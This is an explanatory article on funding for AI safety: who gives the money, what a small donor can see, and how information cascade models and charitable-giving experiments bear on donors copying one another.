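# Herding and information cascades in AI safety donations

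## Who funds AI safety and what a small donor can see

Herding means that many people make the same choice, for whatever reason. An information cascade is a kind of herding in which each person rationally ignores their private information and copies earlier choices, so later choices add no information. Both can arise in charitable giving wherever donors can see one another's choices, and most easily where donors have little else to go on. AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, is one such field. A few large funders supply most of its money. No independent body rigorously rates its charities, so a person with a few thousand dollars to give often starts from what somebody else has chosen.

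### The funders

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Its staff usually find grantees through their own research instead of waiting for applications. Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors, designing their giving strategies and recommending grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organizes grant rounds in which part-time recommenders assess the applicants. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was its only funder until Moskovitz joined him in 2026.

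The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and Manifund also matter to people who give smaller sums. The LTFF made grants to individuals and new projects from 2017 until August 2026, when its parent organization, EA Funds, closed it and replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund. Manifund runs a public website where projects raise money and anyone can contribute, either to a project or to a "regrantor", a person who decides where to pass donations on.

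Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest last updated on November 1, has the following sums.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Source of money or way of working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | Mainly Tuna and Moskovitz |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Owns a large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Advises major donors |
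| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Swiss nonprofit; AI misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | Pools money from well over a dozen donors; Europe and Asia |
| SFF | $35M | $64M | Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | New in July 2026; several funders share one set of evaluators |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | Many donors; urgent gaps |
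| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Eric and Wendy Schmidt; academic research |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | Fast grants to individuals and new projects |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10M | German investor Jan Beckers |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Public platform |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly LTFF) | $1.2M | $4M | Open to public donations |
| Sum of the rows | $566M | $1,852M | |

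Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total, though both percentages are rough. Its 2025 figure includes $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general, and without that money its share drops to about 67%. Its $1 billion for 2026 also covers catastrophic risks in general. But Coefficient makes some grants that its public database omits, so it may have given more to AI safety in 2025 than the table shows.

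The apparent fall in Coefficient's share between the two years depends largely on other funders' planned giving. Manifund estimated the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million from general statements, because the foundation had published no list of its AI grants. Without that estimate, Coefficient's share for 2026 is 62%. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit that also covers its other causes, including animal welfare.

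Some rows also overlap. Coefficient gave BlueDot a three-year grant of $25.6 million in 2025, and BlueDot now makes its own grants. The tactical fund makes some of its grants through Manifund's platform. Moskovitz's funding matters more for who decides, because one couple's fortune helps fund several rows that look separate. He pays for $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, and he also funds Lightcone Commons. The table omits gifts that individuals make directly to organizations and many small funders. Manifund's grants database, Trace, covers more than 800 funders.

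Funding concentration is the degree to which a field's money comes from few funders or goes to few organizations. These sums measure only the funder side. Concentration there is almost certainly high, whichever percentage is used.

### Why AI safety has no GiveWell

Donors to global health can use GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007. GiveWell estimates how much good particular charities do per dollar and publishes its reasoning. This method suits a charity that hands out malaria nets, because an evaluator can count the nets, check whether families use them, and draw on trials that measured how many deaths nets prevent.

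AI safety work produces almost no results that a donor can count. A research group may publish a technique for detecting deception in AI models, but its value depends on whether it works on systems that nobody has built yet. A policy group may spend years on a law that never passes, or that passes for other reasons. Feedback is slow, and when the goal is to prevent a catastrophe, it may never be possible to tell whether a particular grant helped.

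Funders also disagree about the goal. Tallinn's priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. Macroscopic pays for work on the welfare of AI systems. Schmidt Sciences supports safety research, but its broader AI portfolio leans towards speeding up AI capabilities. Two evaluators could agree on every fact about an organization and still rank it differently if one thinks AI development should slow down and the other wants safer systems built at the present pace. Evaluators of charities that distribute malaria nets rarely face such a deep disagreement about goals.

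A safety project can also do harm, whereas a failed health programme has usually only wasted its money. For instance, research meant for safety can make AI systems more capable, and clumsy advocacy can harden opposition. Concern about such harm led SFF's organizers in 2026 to form a panel of nine outside organizations and ask it for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose balance of good and bad effects was in dispute. The panel's opinions are not binding. An evaluator who published a single score for each such project would have to settle disputes that experts in the field have left open.

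Small donors have partial substitutes for GiveWell's kind of analysis. Trace records who gave how much to whom across more than 4,900 grants, but it doesn't estimate what those grants achieved. In 2026, reviewers for grantmaking.ai, an initiative housed under Manifund, looked at 581 applications and endorsed 91, and 33 projects shared $1 million. That process is closer to a first sorting of applicants than to GiveWell's analysis.

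### What reaches a small donor

Professional advice is mostly for large donors. Manifund reports that Coefficient is recruiting funders who give more than $250,000 a year. Longview is interested in advising donors of at least $1 million a year, and its private funds are open to those who give over $100,000. Lightcone Commons has no strict minimum but wants there to be some real chance that a donor will distribute $50,000 in the coming round. Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund take donations from the general public. A donor with $5,000 who wants to choose organizations themselves has to rely on public information.

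Much of that comes from recommendation posts, which are public articles in which one person or a small team says which organizations they would fund. The authors usually give reasons. A reader can check some of them, such as a judgement of a published paper, but has to trust the author on others, such as a good impression from a private conversation.

A donor can see from a funder's grant list how much an organization received and when, but not most of the reasoning behind the grant. The lists are also incomplete. As of November 2026, Coefficient's database lacked a $160 million grant to an organization called Resolution and a grant of more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a safety research group. About 123 of the LTFF's grants, worth $4.9 million in total, were missing from EA Funds' public database. Published recommendations can also be withdrawn, as SFF did with one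 in October 2026 after learning of public statements by the recipient.

An organization's absence from a grant list is even harder to interpret, because the list doesn't show the reason for it. The funder may have studied the organization and turned it down, the organization may never have applied, or the funder's staff may never have come across it. The last is a real possibility at Coefficient, where staff mostly look for grantees themselves.

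A matching pledge is a promise by one donor to give if others do. Tallinn offered $10 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons on condition that other funders put in $10 million. A small donor learns from such an offer that a very wealthy donor is willing to back the venture, and on what terms, but doesn't learn that donor's reasons.

Fundraising appeals give many reasons to donate, but they are written by people who want the money. They are also the main place to learn about an organization's room for more funding, meaning how much more money it could use well. Appeals on Manifund are public, so a donor can at least compare several.

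Friends' choices are often both the most vivid and the least informative evidence a small donor sees. A friend who says only "I gave to them last year" reveals a decision but not the reasons for it. A friend who does explain may have read the same recommendation post as the donor.

It matters whether donors can see each other's reasons or only their choices, because one donor may know something about an organization that others do not. Economists call this a private signal, and it is more likely to be right than wrong. A founder's former colleague, for example, may know how the founder responds when an experiment fails. If the colleague writes this down, other donors can weigh it against what they know. If the colleague only donates, they have to guess whether the gift reflects knowledge, friendship or someone else's recommendation.

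An organization is legible to the extent that outsiders can verify its quality, for example from published papers or an established record. An illegible grantee is a person or project whose merits are hard to verify without local knowledge. A typical example is a young researcher who has published nothing but whom three colleagues think brilliant.

A small donor who watches large funders also has to consider funging, which happens when one donor's gift leads another funder to give less to the same organization. Suppose an organization needs $1 million and a large funder intends to cover whatever other donors don't. A gift of $10,000 then lowers the large funder's grant by $10,000. The organization ends up with the same budget, and the small donor's money in effect goes to whatever the large funder pays for next. To predict this, the donor would need to know the large funder's plans, but grant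 lists contain only its past decisions.

### New donors from AI company wealth

The number of people in this position may soon grow. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has several founders with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 18 that it had priced 980 million shares at $83 each and expected trading to start on the Nasdaq the next day. The shares closed their first day at $97.17 and stood at $87.64 on November 23, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) in the magazine *Fortune*. On November 24 they were below the offer price, according to *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, a Swedish news report by Dagens PS.

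About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a programme under which the company matches the shares they pledge to charity, three for one for longer-serving employees and one for one for newer ones. Anthropic has 5,300 employees, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story, so about 2,650 take part. Former staff may also donate, and The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that the listing is creating thousands of paper millionaires among current and former employees. Just over 60 current and former employees have promised at least 10% of their income through the pledge organization Giving What We Can. These figures cover all kinds of charity, and it is unknown how many donors will choose AI safety. The Associated Press found global health and animal charities preparing for the same money.

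Canelakes cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that Anthropic employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would draw roughly $53 billion in matching shares at $95 a share. Even one-fortieth of that combined sum would equal the total of the 2026 column in the funder table. The seven co-founders have separately pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but Anthropic's filing describes those pledges as voluntary and revocable.

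Some of the giving has begun. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* reports that employees donated shares in August 2026 and that Anthropic recorded a $2 billion expense to match them, which it settled in October with about 28 million non-voting shares. At matching rates between one for one and three for one, the employees' own gifts would have been worth between about $0.7 billion and $2 billion.

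Most of the rest will come later. Restrictions on selling shares lift in stages for employees and other holders, from the first trading day until well into 2027, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring. Part of the money will also pass through donor-advised funds, where donors set money aside for charity and decide later who receives it. The law sets no yearly minimum for payments out of these funds, so years may pass before an organization receives a grant. OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor, may go public as early as 2027 and add more donors.

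Charities are already courting the people who will advise these donors. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who directs the research funder Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that relationships with philanthropic advisers may matter more than his contacts with a couple of Anthropic employees. An employee who gives $1 million a year can expect advice from Longview, but one who gives $20,000 falls below the thresholds and will read the same posts, grant lists and appeals as everyone else.

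## What an information cascade is and how one starts

Donors who read the same posts and grant lists can end up copying one another even if each reasons well. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) used a small mathematical model to explain how this happens. They had fashions, farming methods and medical habits in mind, but the model also fits donors who decide one after another whether to fund an organization.

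### Three donors in a row

Suppose an organization is either worth funding or not, and the odds are even before anyone looks into it. Each donor has a private signal, favourable or unfavourable, which is right with probability p (0.7 in the example that follows). The signals' errors are independent. Donors decide in a known order, and each sees whether earlier donors gave but not what they knew. They all want to give if the organization is worth funding and to decline if it isn't, and nobody gains from agreeing with the others.

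Ada decides first. She has only her own signal, so she gives if it is favourable and declines if it is not. Anyone who sees her choice can work out her signal.

Ben decides second. Suppose Ada gave. If Ben's signal is also favourable, he gives too. If it is unfavourable, it exactly cancels Ada's, so the odds are even again and in the model he tosses a coin.

Cora decides third and sees two gifts. She knows that Ada's signal was favourable. Ben's probably was too, though he may have had an unfavourable signal and tossed a coin. If the organization is worth funding, the chance of two gifts is 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595, where 0.85 is Ben's 70% chance of a favourable signal plus a 15% chance that he gets an unfavourable one and gives after a coin toss. If the organization is not worth funding, the chance is 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195. From the gifts alone, Cora should therefore put the probability that it is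 worth funding at 0.595/(0.595 + 0.195), or about 75%. An unfavourable signal of her own lowers this only to about 57%, so she still does better to give. She would also give on a favourable signal, so her private signal no longer affects her choice and an information cascade has begun.

Dan, the fourth donor, sees three gifts but learns nothing from Cora's, because she would have given whatever her own signal was. He is therefore in the same position as Cora and makes the same choice, as does everyone after him. A thousand gifts may then be based on two favourable signals, or on one favourable signal and a coin toss. Each donor acts rationally, making the choice most likely to be right, but has no reason to consider what later donors could learn from it.

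If Ada and Ben make different choices, their signals cancel out and Cora decides as if she were first. A cascade begins as soon as gifts outnumber refusals by two, or the reverse. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that even with very weak signals, the chance that no cascade has begun after ten donors is below 0.1%.

Refusals can cascade in the same way. If Ada and Ben both decline, Cora should put the chance that the organization is worth funding at about 25%. A favourable signal of her own raises that to only 43%, so she declines, and so do all later donors. In the model, about a quarter of organizations that deserve funding would be refused it in this way. The 1992 paper gives the example of a manuscript that two journals have turned down. A referee at a third journal who learns of this has reason to reject it too, even if he rather likes it. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*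 (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of thirty years of research, cites a study by Zhang (2010) in which patients refused good kidneys for transplant because patients ahead of them in the queue had refused them.

Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar model in 1992. In it, people choose from a continuous range of options, only one of which is right, and a choice close to the right one earns no more than any other wrong choice. Some people have no signal. Others have a signal that is either exactly right or worthless, and they can't tell which. A donor who has to pick one organization from a very large number is in a similar position. An earlier donor's pick has some chance of being right, while an organization picked at random has almost none, so later donors repeat the earlier pick and may all settle on the wrong organization. Banerjee called this "herding",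 a word that has several meanings in economics.

### How often a cascade is right

The arithmetic for Cora also gives the long-run accuracy of a cascade. Suppose the organization is worth funding. After two donors, a cascade of gifts has begun with probability 0.595 and a cascade of refusals with probability 0.195. With the remaining probability of 0.21, the first two signals have cancelled out and the process restarts. The chance that the cascade, when it comes, is correct is therefore 0.595/0.79, or about 75%. For any accuracy p the chance is

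p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)).

A late donor who sees all earlier choices is thus right 75% of the time, compared with 70% if she relied only on her own signal. If nine donors shared their signals and followed the majority, they would be right about 90% of the time. Three donors doing the same would be right 78% of the time, more often than even the thousandth donor in a cascade.

| Accuracy of one private signal | Late donor, if an undecided donor tosses a coin | Late donor, if an undecided donor follows her own signal | Majority view of nine pooled signals |
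|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63% | 69% | 73% |
| 70% | 75% | 84% | 90% |
| 80% | 86% | 94% | 98% |

Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2018), in *How fragile are information cascades?*, assume that a person whose evidence is evenly balanced follows her own signal instead of tossing a coin. Two gifts in a row then always reflect two favourable signals, and the chance of a correct cascade rises to p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), or 84% in the example. Mild overconfidence has the same effect, because if Ben slightly overrates his own signal, he never needs to toss a coin. Donors from Cora onwards then make better choices on average.

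The order in which signals arrive can decide the outcome. If two of the first four donors have favourable signals and the other two have unfavourable ones, everybody gives when the two favourable signals come first and declines when the two unfavourable ones do. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) observed something similar in online music markets where people could see earlier downloads. When they ran several such markets separately, a song's popularity in one was only weakly correlated with its popularity in another, according to the 2021 survey.

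### A recommender whom everyone sees first

Now suppose that a widely read recommender publishes her choice before any donor decides, and that she is right 71% of the time. A donor who has an unfavourable signal but sees a favourable recommendation should put the chance that the organization is worth funding at just over 51%, so the donor gives. Every donor therefore follows the recommendation and is right 71% of the time. Without the recommender, late donors would have been right 75% of the time. Ada and Ben each gain one percentage point, but everyone from Cora onwards does worse.

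Late donors would do better with a slightly worse recommender. If she is right only 69% of the time, donors follow their own signals when those conflict with her choice. Their choices then reveal what they know, and a cascade starts only after some of that knowledge has accumulated. With these numbers, late donors in the model are right about 80% of the time. Raising the recommender's accuracy from 69% to 71% therefore lowers theirs by about nine points. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved the general result in 1992 and noted that the best-informed person might plausibly decide first, since that person has the least to gain from waiting.

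In this model, a better-informed recommender whom all donors see first helps late donors only if she is right more than about 75% of the time. If undecided donors follow their own signals instead of tossing a coin, the threshold rises to 84%. A recommender who is right 95% of the time clears both thresholds, and donors should be glad to copy her. The danger comes from a recommender whom everyone reads but who is only slightly better informed than they are. The Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, guarded against a similar problem by having judges vote in inverse order of seniority, so that junior judges committed themselves before hearing from the most respected ones.

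Any information that reaches everyone at the start can have the same effect, not just a recommendation. A public report helps each donor directly, but it also brings donors closer to ignoring their private signals, so later donors learn less from earlier choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this the principle of countervailing adjustment in their 2021 survey. Early information can do more harm than good on average if it is weak, but it benefits everyone if it is very strong.

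These thresholds apply when donors know how accurate the recommender is and see only her choice. An AI safety donor usually knows much less about a recommender's accuracy but can often read her reasons.

### Why cascades break easily

Each new gift makes a cascade look stronger but adds no evidence. Cora puts the chance that the organization is worth funding at 75% after two gifts, and a donor who sees a thousand gifts should put it at 75% too. If a critical report then appears that is only as reliable as one donor's private signal, the chance falls to about 57%. If the next donor also has an unfavourable private signal, the chance falls to 36% and she declines. The cascade is over because private signals affect choices again.

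Bikhchandani and colleagues showed that public information weaker than a single private signal is enough to end a cascade. They calculated that when private signals are right 75% of the time, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade with probability 0.81 if no public information arrives. An average of one public release per thousand people raises this to 0.86, and an average of ten raises it to 0.98. Once a cascade has started, more public information can only help, because donors' choices no longer reveal any private information that it could crowd out.

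The possibility of change can also end a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a case with a 5% chance that the better choice has switched just before the 101st person decides. That person then follows her own signal again, and the crowd's behaviour reverses with a probability of over 9%, nearly twice the chance that anything has changed. A charity's appointment of a new director might have this effect.

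In many fields, people discover their mistakes by seeing the results. In a New Mexico village, the share of growers who planted a new hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, because it yielded three times as much as the old seed. Two years later only 3% planted it, because the villagers had decided it tasted worse. Donors to AI safety rarely get such clear feedback, so an error among them could last longer. Even visible results don't guarantee that people find the best option. If everyone can see that one option works fairly well, people may settle on it and never try another that would have worked better.

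### Other reasons donors converge

Many donors can fund the same organization without a cascade because they share the same evidence. If ten people read the same published research and each judges it good, none of them has ignored a private signal. Their agreement is still weaker support than ten separate investigations would be, because a flaw in the research could mislead all ten.

Shared values can produce the same pattern. Donors who want AI development to slow down tend to favour the same advocacy groups, and an outsider who sees their gifts learns mostly about their goals. The cascade model is limited here because it assumes that everyone has the same aim. A donor who knows that others want something different should give less weight to their choices, so she may keep following her own signal for longer.

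Professionals may copy each other to protect their reputations. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) modelled managers who imitate one another to appear competent. A grantmaker who backs a famous organization shares the blame with other funders if it fails, but one who backs an unknown researcher has to explain a failure alone. Grantmakers worried about their reputations may therefore copy others even when they believe the others are wrong. This differs from a cascade, in which donors follow the crowd because they believe its choice is the better bet.

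Matching pledges and funding thresholds give donors a practical reason to coordinate. If a project needs at least $500,000 to start, a gift to it is worth more when others also give. In the model, even a tiny benefit from agreement leads Ben to copy Ada when his signal conflicts with her choice, instead of tossing a coin. Everyone then follows Ada, so all the gifts rest on her signal alone. An incentive to coordinate can therefore start a cascade, as well as produce giving that only looks like one. Falling returns to further gifts have the opposite effect, because they give donors a reason not to copy earlier gifts.

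One way to tell these causes apart is to ask what donors would do if they couldn't see earlier choices. Donors in a cascade would follow their private signals and make more varied choices, while donors with shared evidence or values would still choose similarly. Donors who copy others for the sake of their reputations could act on their own views if they gave anonymously. Conformity based on sanctions or practical benefits also becomes harder to disrupt as more people join, whereas a cascade still rests on little evidence.

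An observer can rarely separate these causes from a grant list alone. To separate them in an experiment, Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, elicited participants' beliefs as well as observing their choices. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated earlier cascade experiments and added a version that rewarded people for agreeing with others. They observed substantial cascades.

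### How well the model fits donors

Donors differ from Ada, Ben and Cora in several ways, some of which make cascades less likely. The most important is that recommendation posts contain reasons. If every donor published her whole signal, the shared evidence would keep growing and later donors would almost certainly come to make the right choice. Real posts give only some of the reasons, and people seldom pass on everything they heard from others. The online appendix to the 2021 survey has a version of the model in which each person sees the private signal of the person just before her, and wrong cascades still form and can last forever. Reasons therefore weaken cascades without ruling them out, and they help only readers who consider them. Someone who skips to the list of recommended organizations sees only other people's choices, as in the original model.

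Investigating an organization also takes time, which makes copying more attractive. Suppose Ben needs even a few minutes to get a private signal. After Ada's gift, a favourable signal would only confirm what he was going to do, and an unfavourable one would leave him undecided. He gains nothing by investigating, so he copies Ada, and later donors do the same. They are then right 70% of the time, the same as if each had investigated alone, but with less work. If donors also sometimes misread what others did, the followers do worse than they would have done alone. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that in that case the few donors who go against the majority tend to be better informed than the rest. This version probably describes small donors better than the original model, in which getting a signal takes no effort.

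Donors can split their gifts and vary the size, which could in principle prevent cascades altogether. If the size of each gift reflected exactly how confident the donor was, later donors could work out every signal. But with only a few possible sizes, the extra choice may make things worse. In one example from the survey, people can choose 0, ½ or 1, which for a donor might mean giving nothing, half of her budget or all of it. The penalty for an error grows with the square of its size. When signals are right 70% of the time, the first person chooses ½ regardless of her signal, because the penalty for a large error would be so high. Nobody learns anything from her choice, and everyone copies it. With five options instead of three, the typical long-run error falls from 0.5 to below 0.2. But if signals are right only 51% of the time, even 49 options give no improvement over three.

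Two features of real giving make the size of a gift even less revealing. Outsiders rarely know a donor's total budget, so they can't tell whether $5,000 reflects enthusiasm or caution. And if a small donor believes her last dollar would do as much good as her first, she has a reason to give everything to whichever organization looks best. She would then give the same amount whether she was 55% or 95% confident in her choice. So the freedom to vary the size of gifts probably reduces the damage from wrong cascades, but it's unlikely to prevent them.

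Donors don't decide strictly one after another, but the model's conclusions don't require them to. Some must decide after seeing what others did, but a running total of gifts and refusals tells them enough. When people can choose when to decide, those with the best information tend to go first because they have the least to learn by waiting. In a model by Zhang (1997), everyone waits until the best-informed person acts, and then all the others copy that person at once. A quiet period followed by a rush of gifts could therefore be based on even less information than a series of gifts made one at a time. Donors who decide at the same time, without seeing each other's choices, do act on their private signals.

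In practice some donors will always ignore the crowd, and this helps the other donors. Peres and colleagues studied a model in which some people act only on their private signals and nobody else knows who they are. Surprisingly few such people are enough to eventually break wrong cascades. For a long sequence of donors whose signals are right 70% of the time, their formula gives an optimal chance of about 24/t that donor number t relies only on their own signal, or about 2.4% for the thousandth donor.

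Wrong cascades also break down if donors occasionally have private knowledge strong enough to outweigh any number of earlier decisions. Later donors may even have good reason to follow a lone dissenter over a majority, because someone who declines after two others have given probably knows something decisive, as a founder's former colleague might. This protection disappears if getting private information always takes money or effort, because people eventually stop looking.

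Gifts are often public, while decisions not to give usually leave no trace. If donors see only gifts and have no idea how many others have already considered the organization, a cascade of refusals can't start. But donors usually have some idea. An organization that has been raising money for three years and has two donors has presumably approached others. In Herrera and Hörner's (2013) model, people have this rough sense of their place in the sequence, and cascades of refusals can occur. The inference is less certain for AI safety organizations, because some funders may never have come across them.

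### Laboratory tests and the opposite error

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt (1997) developed the standard way to test the theory. In a common classroom version, an urn holds three balls, either two blue and one yellow or two yellow and one blue. Students take turns drawing a ball, looking at it privately, putting it back and announcing a guess about the majority colour. The draw is a private signal that is right two-thirds of the time, and the announced guess corresponds to a donor's gift or refusal. If students follow their own draw when their evidence is evenly balanced, 80% of cascades should be correct. According to Peres and colleagues, most of Anderson and Holt's participants behaved rationally but many did not. Those who departed from the theory often relied mainly or entirely on their own draw.

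*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) found the same tendency in combined data from 13 experiments. When participants would have done better to follow others than their own signal, they usually failed to do so. On average they went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were greater than two to one, although anything better than even odds should have been enough.

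Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) concluded in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?* that the tendency is real but milder than Weizsäcker thought. Weizsäcker had estimated the reliability of the signals from the data, although the experimenters had set it and told participants what it was. The 2012 paper used the true values on a largely overlapping set of 30,683 decisions by 2,948 participants. When following others was the better choice, participants did so 60% of the time, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis. They earned 87% of what the best choices would have earned. When their own signal was the better guide, they followed it 92% of the time.

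In the corrected data, half of the participants went against their own signal once the chance that the others were right reached about 61%. For Cora, who had an unfavourable signal after two gifts, that chance was 57%, so a typical participant in her place would be more likely than not to decline. Declining would be a mistake for her, but it would give later donors information. Real cascades probably start later than the simple model implies and are based on more information.

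Experience with risky decisions doesn't remove the problem. *Information Cascades* (Alevy, Haigh and List, 2006) reports an experiment in which professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade also followed others' wrong choices, even when their own signals pointed the other way. But all of these experiments involve guesses with a known right answer, so evidence on whether donors copy each other has to come from field experiments on giving.

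People can also make the opposite error and count repeated opinions as independent. In a model by Eyster and Rabin (2010), each person assumes that everyone before her acted only on private information, when most of them were copying. The earliest opinions then count many times over, and people become highly confident even when they are wrong. People in the model can adjust their choices as finely as they like, so a wider choice of gift sizes would not protect donors from this mistake.

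In the example with 70% signals, a donor who sees ten gifts in a row and takes them for ten independent judgements will be more than 99.9% sure that the organization is worth funding. If she understood that a cascade had begun with the third gift, she would be 75% sure. The error also makes cascades much harder to break. The overconfident donor would need ten unfavourable signals to return to even odds, while two would change the mind of a donor who recognized the cascade.

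## What experiments on charitable giving show about following other donors

Researchers test whether donors follow one another by telling some potential donors what other people gave and comparing them with potential donors who weren't told. The information may change whether people give, how much they give or which organization they choose. Only a change in the choice of organization bears directly on herding among AI safety donors, because a person who gives $120 instead of $100 to the same charity hasn't followed others to a different one. Most experiments involve a single charity, so they can't detect such a change. Chapman, Dixon and colleagues (2024) call the question of how donors select charities "relatively understudied" in *We Usually Give Like This*.

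### Whether to give and how much

Researchers use the term "social information" for a statement about earlier donors' gifts. In *Follow the crowd*, Van Teunenbroek and Bekkers (2020) tested its effect on crowdfunding, in which a campaign collects many small gifts online. Their field experiment had 24,070 participants. Donors who saw social information gave 17% more on average, the equivalent of €23.40 instead of €20, but the share of people who gave did not change. The effect was strongest at the beginning of a campaign, perhaps because visitors then have little other information. The experiment doesn't show whether earlier gifts led anyone to prefer one campaign to another.

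An earlier gift might influence donors by showing what people do or by suggesting what they ought to do. Researchers tried to separate these two effects in an online experiment in March 2019. The 1,029 British participants each won a £10 gift card and could donate any part of it to a charity of their choice. Some read that earlier participants had given £5. Others read that earlier participants thought people like them should give £5. Another group read both statements, and a control group read neither.

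The researchers left out 176 people who gave away the whole £10. Among the remaining donors, the average gift rose from £4.10 to £4.53, or 10%, when people read a message about what they should give. Reading what others had given raised it by 9%, just short of statistical significance. The difference between the two effects was far too small to show that one message works better. Reading both messages raised gifts by 6%, which was also not significant, and no message clearly changed the number of donors. Participants chose a charity, but the messages mentioned only amounts, so this was another test of how much people give.

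Hearing about a large gift can put people off donating. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Reluctant donors and their reactions to social information*, participants, most of whom had earned $15, first decided whether to donate to a Pittsburgh charity and then decided how much. Those who heard about a large earlier gift before the first decision were more likely to opt out, but those who heard about it only after agreeing to donate gave more. Sabato (2025), in *Thinking of norms—or being told what they are*, found the same pattern among 376 participants, whether the high figure described what others gave or what people ought to give.

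People give less when they see that others gave little. In *Neural asymmetry in aligning with generous versus selfish descriptive norms*, participants donated €25.66 on average when they knew nothing about others' gifts, €22.54 after seeing a selfish norm, and €29.36 after seeing a generous one.

Concern about looking or feeling stingy explains these reactions better than the idea that donors treat others' gifts as evidence about a charity. If a large gift suggested that the charity was good, more people should want to give to it, but some withdrew instead.

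### A lead donor's gift as evidence of quality

Donors who want a project to succeed have less reason to give once somebody else has paid for much of it. Economic models in which everyone knows a charity's quality therefore predict that the charity gains nothing by announcing the first gift, and may even lose money. Fundraisers nevertheless like to open campaigns by announcing a large gift. *The informational value of sequential fundraising* (Vesterlund, 2002) cites a telethon that read out pledges only some of the time. Local segments raised $771 an hour with the announcements and $412 without them, though the organizers often departed from their schedule.

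In Vesterlund's explanation, the first gift can reveal what the first donor knows. Her model has two donors and a charity that is equally likely to be valuable or worthless. The first donor can pay to find out which before giving, and the second then sees the size of the first gift. If each donor has $9,000 and neither investigates, they give $2,000 in total. If both knew that the charity was valuable, they would give $6,000 in total. If the first donor investigates, finds that the charity is valuable and has her gift announced, they give more than $6,000 in total, and about $6,400 in one version of the model.

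The total rises above $6,000 because the first donor has to prove that she investigated. An uninformed donor could also give generously, hoping the second donor would add to the gift, so the informed donor gives enough that imitating her would not be worthwhile. In the version with $6,400, she has to give about $3,900, compared with the $3,000 she would give if everyone knew the charity was valuable.

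Vesterlund also considered a second donor who can investigate, and concluded that she never will after an announced gift. She would pay for information only if she thought the first donor had none. But if she were going to investigate, the first donor would do best to investigate too and, if the charity was good, pretend not to know. The second donor can work this out, so she assumes the first donor is informed and saves her money. Copying does no harm here because the investigation is perfectly reliable. If it were right only 70% of the time, both gifts would depend on a single fallible signal, as in the cascade model when Ben has to spend time on research.

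People may also copy a first gift out of reciprocity, answering one generous act with another. *Why Announce Leadership Contributions?* (Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund, 2001) compared this motive with quality signalling in a laboratory. When only the first donor knew the value of a shared fund, second donors copied the first gift, and first donors correctly expected them to. When both donors knew the value, announcing the first gift made no difference. Reciprocity should have affected giving in both cases, so it probably wasn't the main reason for the copying. *After You* (2003), by the same researchers, let donors determine the order. Total giving is higher when the informed donor goes first, because the other donor copies her and she takes this into account.

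Field evidence is harder to interpret. List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) wrote to households for a university's fundraising campaign and varied the share of the goal that "seed money" already covered. Contributions were nearly six times as high with 67% covered as with 10%. A large initial sum may suggest that somebody has checked the project, but it also makes the goal easier to reach. Krasteva and Saboury (2018), in *Informative fundraising*, note that seed money has done better relative to matching gifts in recent experiments than existing theory predicts. In their model, both the lead donor's gift and the charity's choice between seed money and matching can reveal quality.

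Karlan and List (2012) tested whether naming a major donor increases other people's gifts. A charity that works on poverty wrote to people who had never given to it and offered to match their gifts. Some letters named the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation as the source of the matching money, while others left the source unnamed. The letters that named the foundation brought in more and larger gifts. Both groups were offered the same match, so the difference came from the name. Recipients may have assumed that the foundation had vetted the charity, though some may have liked being associated with the foundation. The experiment measured whether people gave to one charity and how much, so it doesn't show whether they would have chosen that charity over another.

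Drouvelis and Marx (2019), in *Dimensions of Donation Preferences*, found little sign that people treat others' gifts as a signal of a charity's quality. Their participants earned money in a laboratory and decided how much they would give to a local charity if other people gave various amounts. Three-quarters of them gave more when others in the room or in earlier sessions had given more. An extra gift of £0.45 per person from an anonymous donor had no effect. Drouvelis and Marx concluded that participants wanted to follow a social norm and used their peers' gifts to learn what it was.

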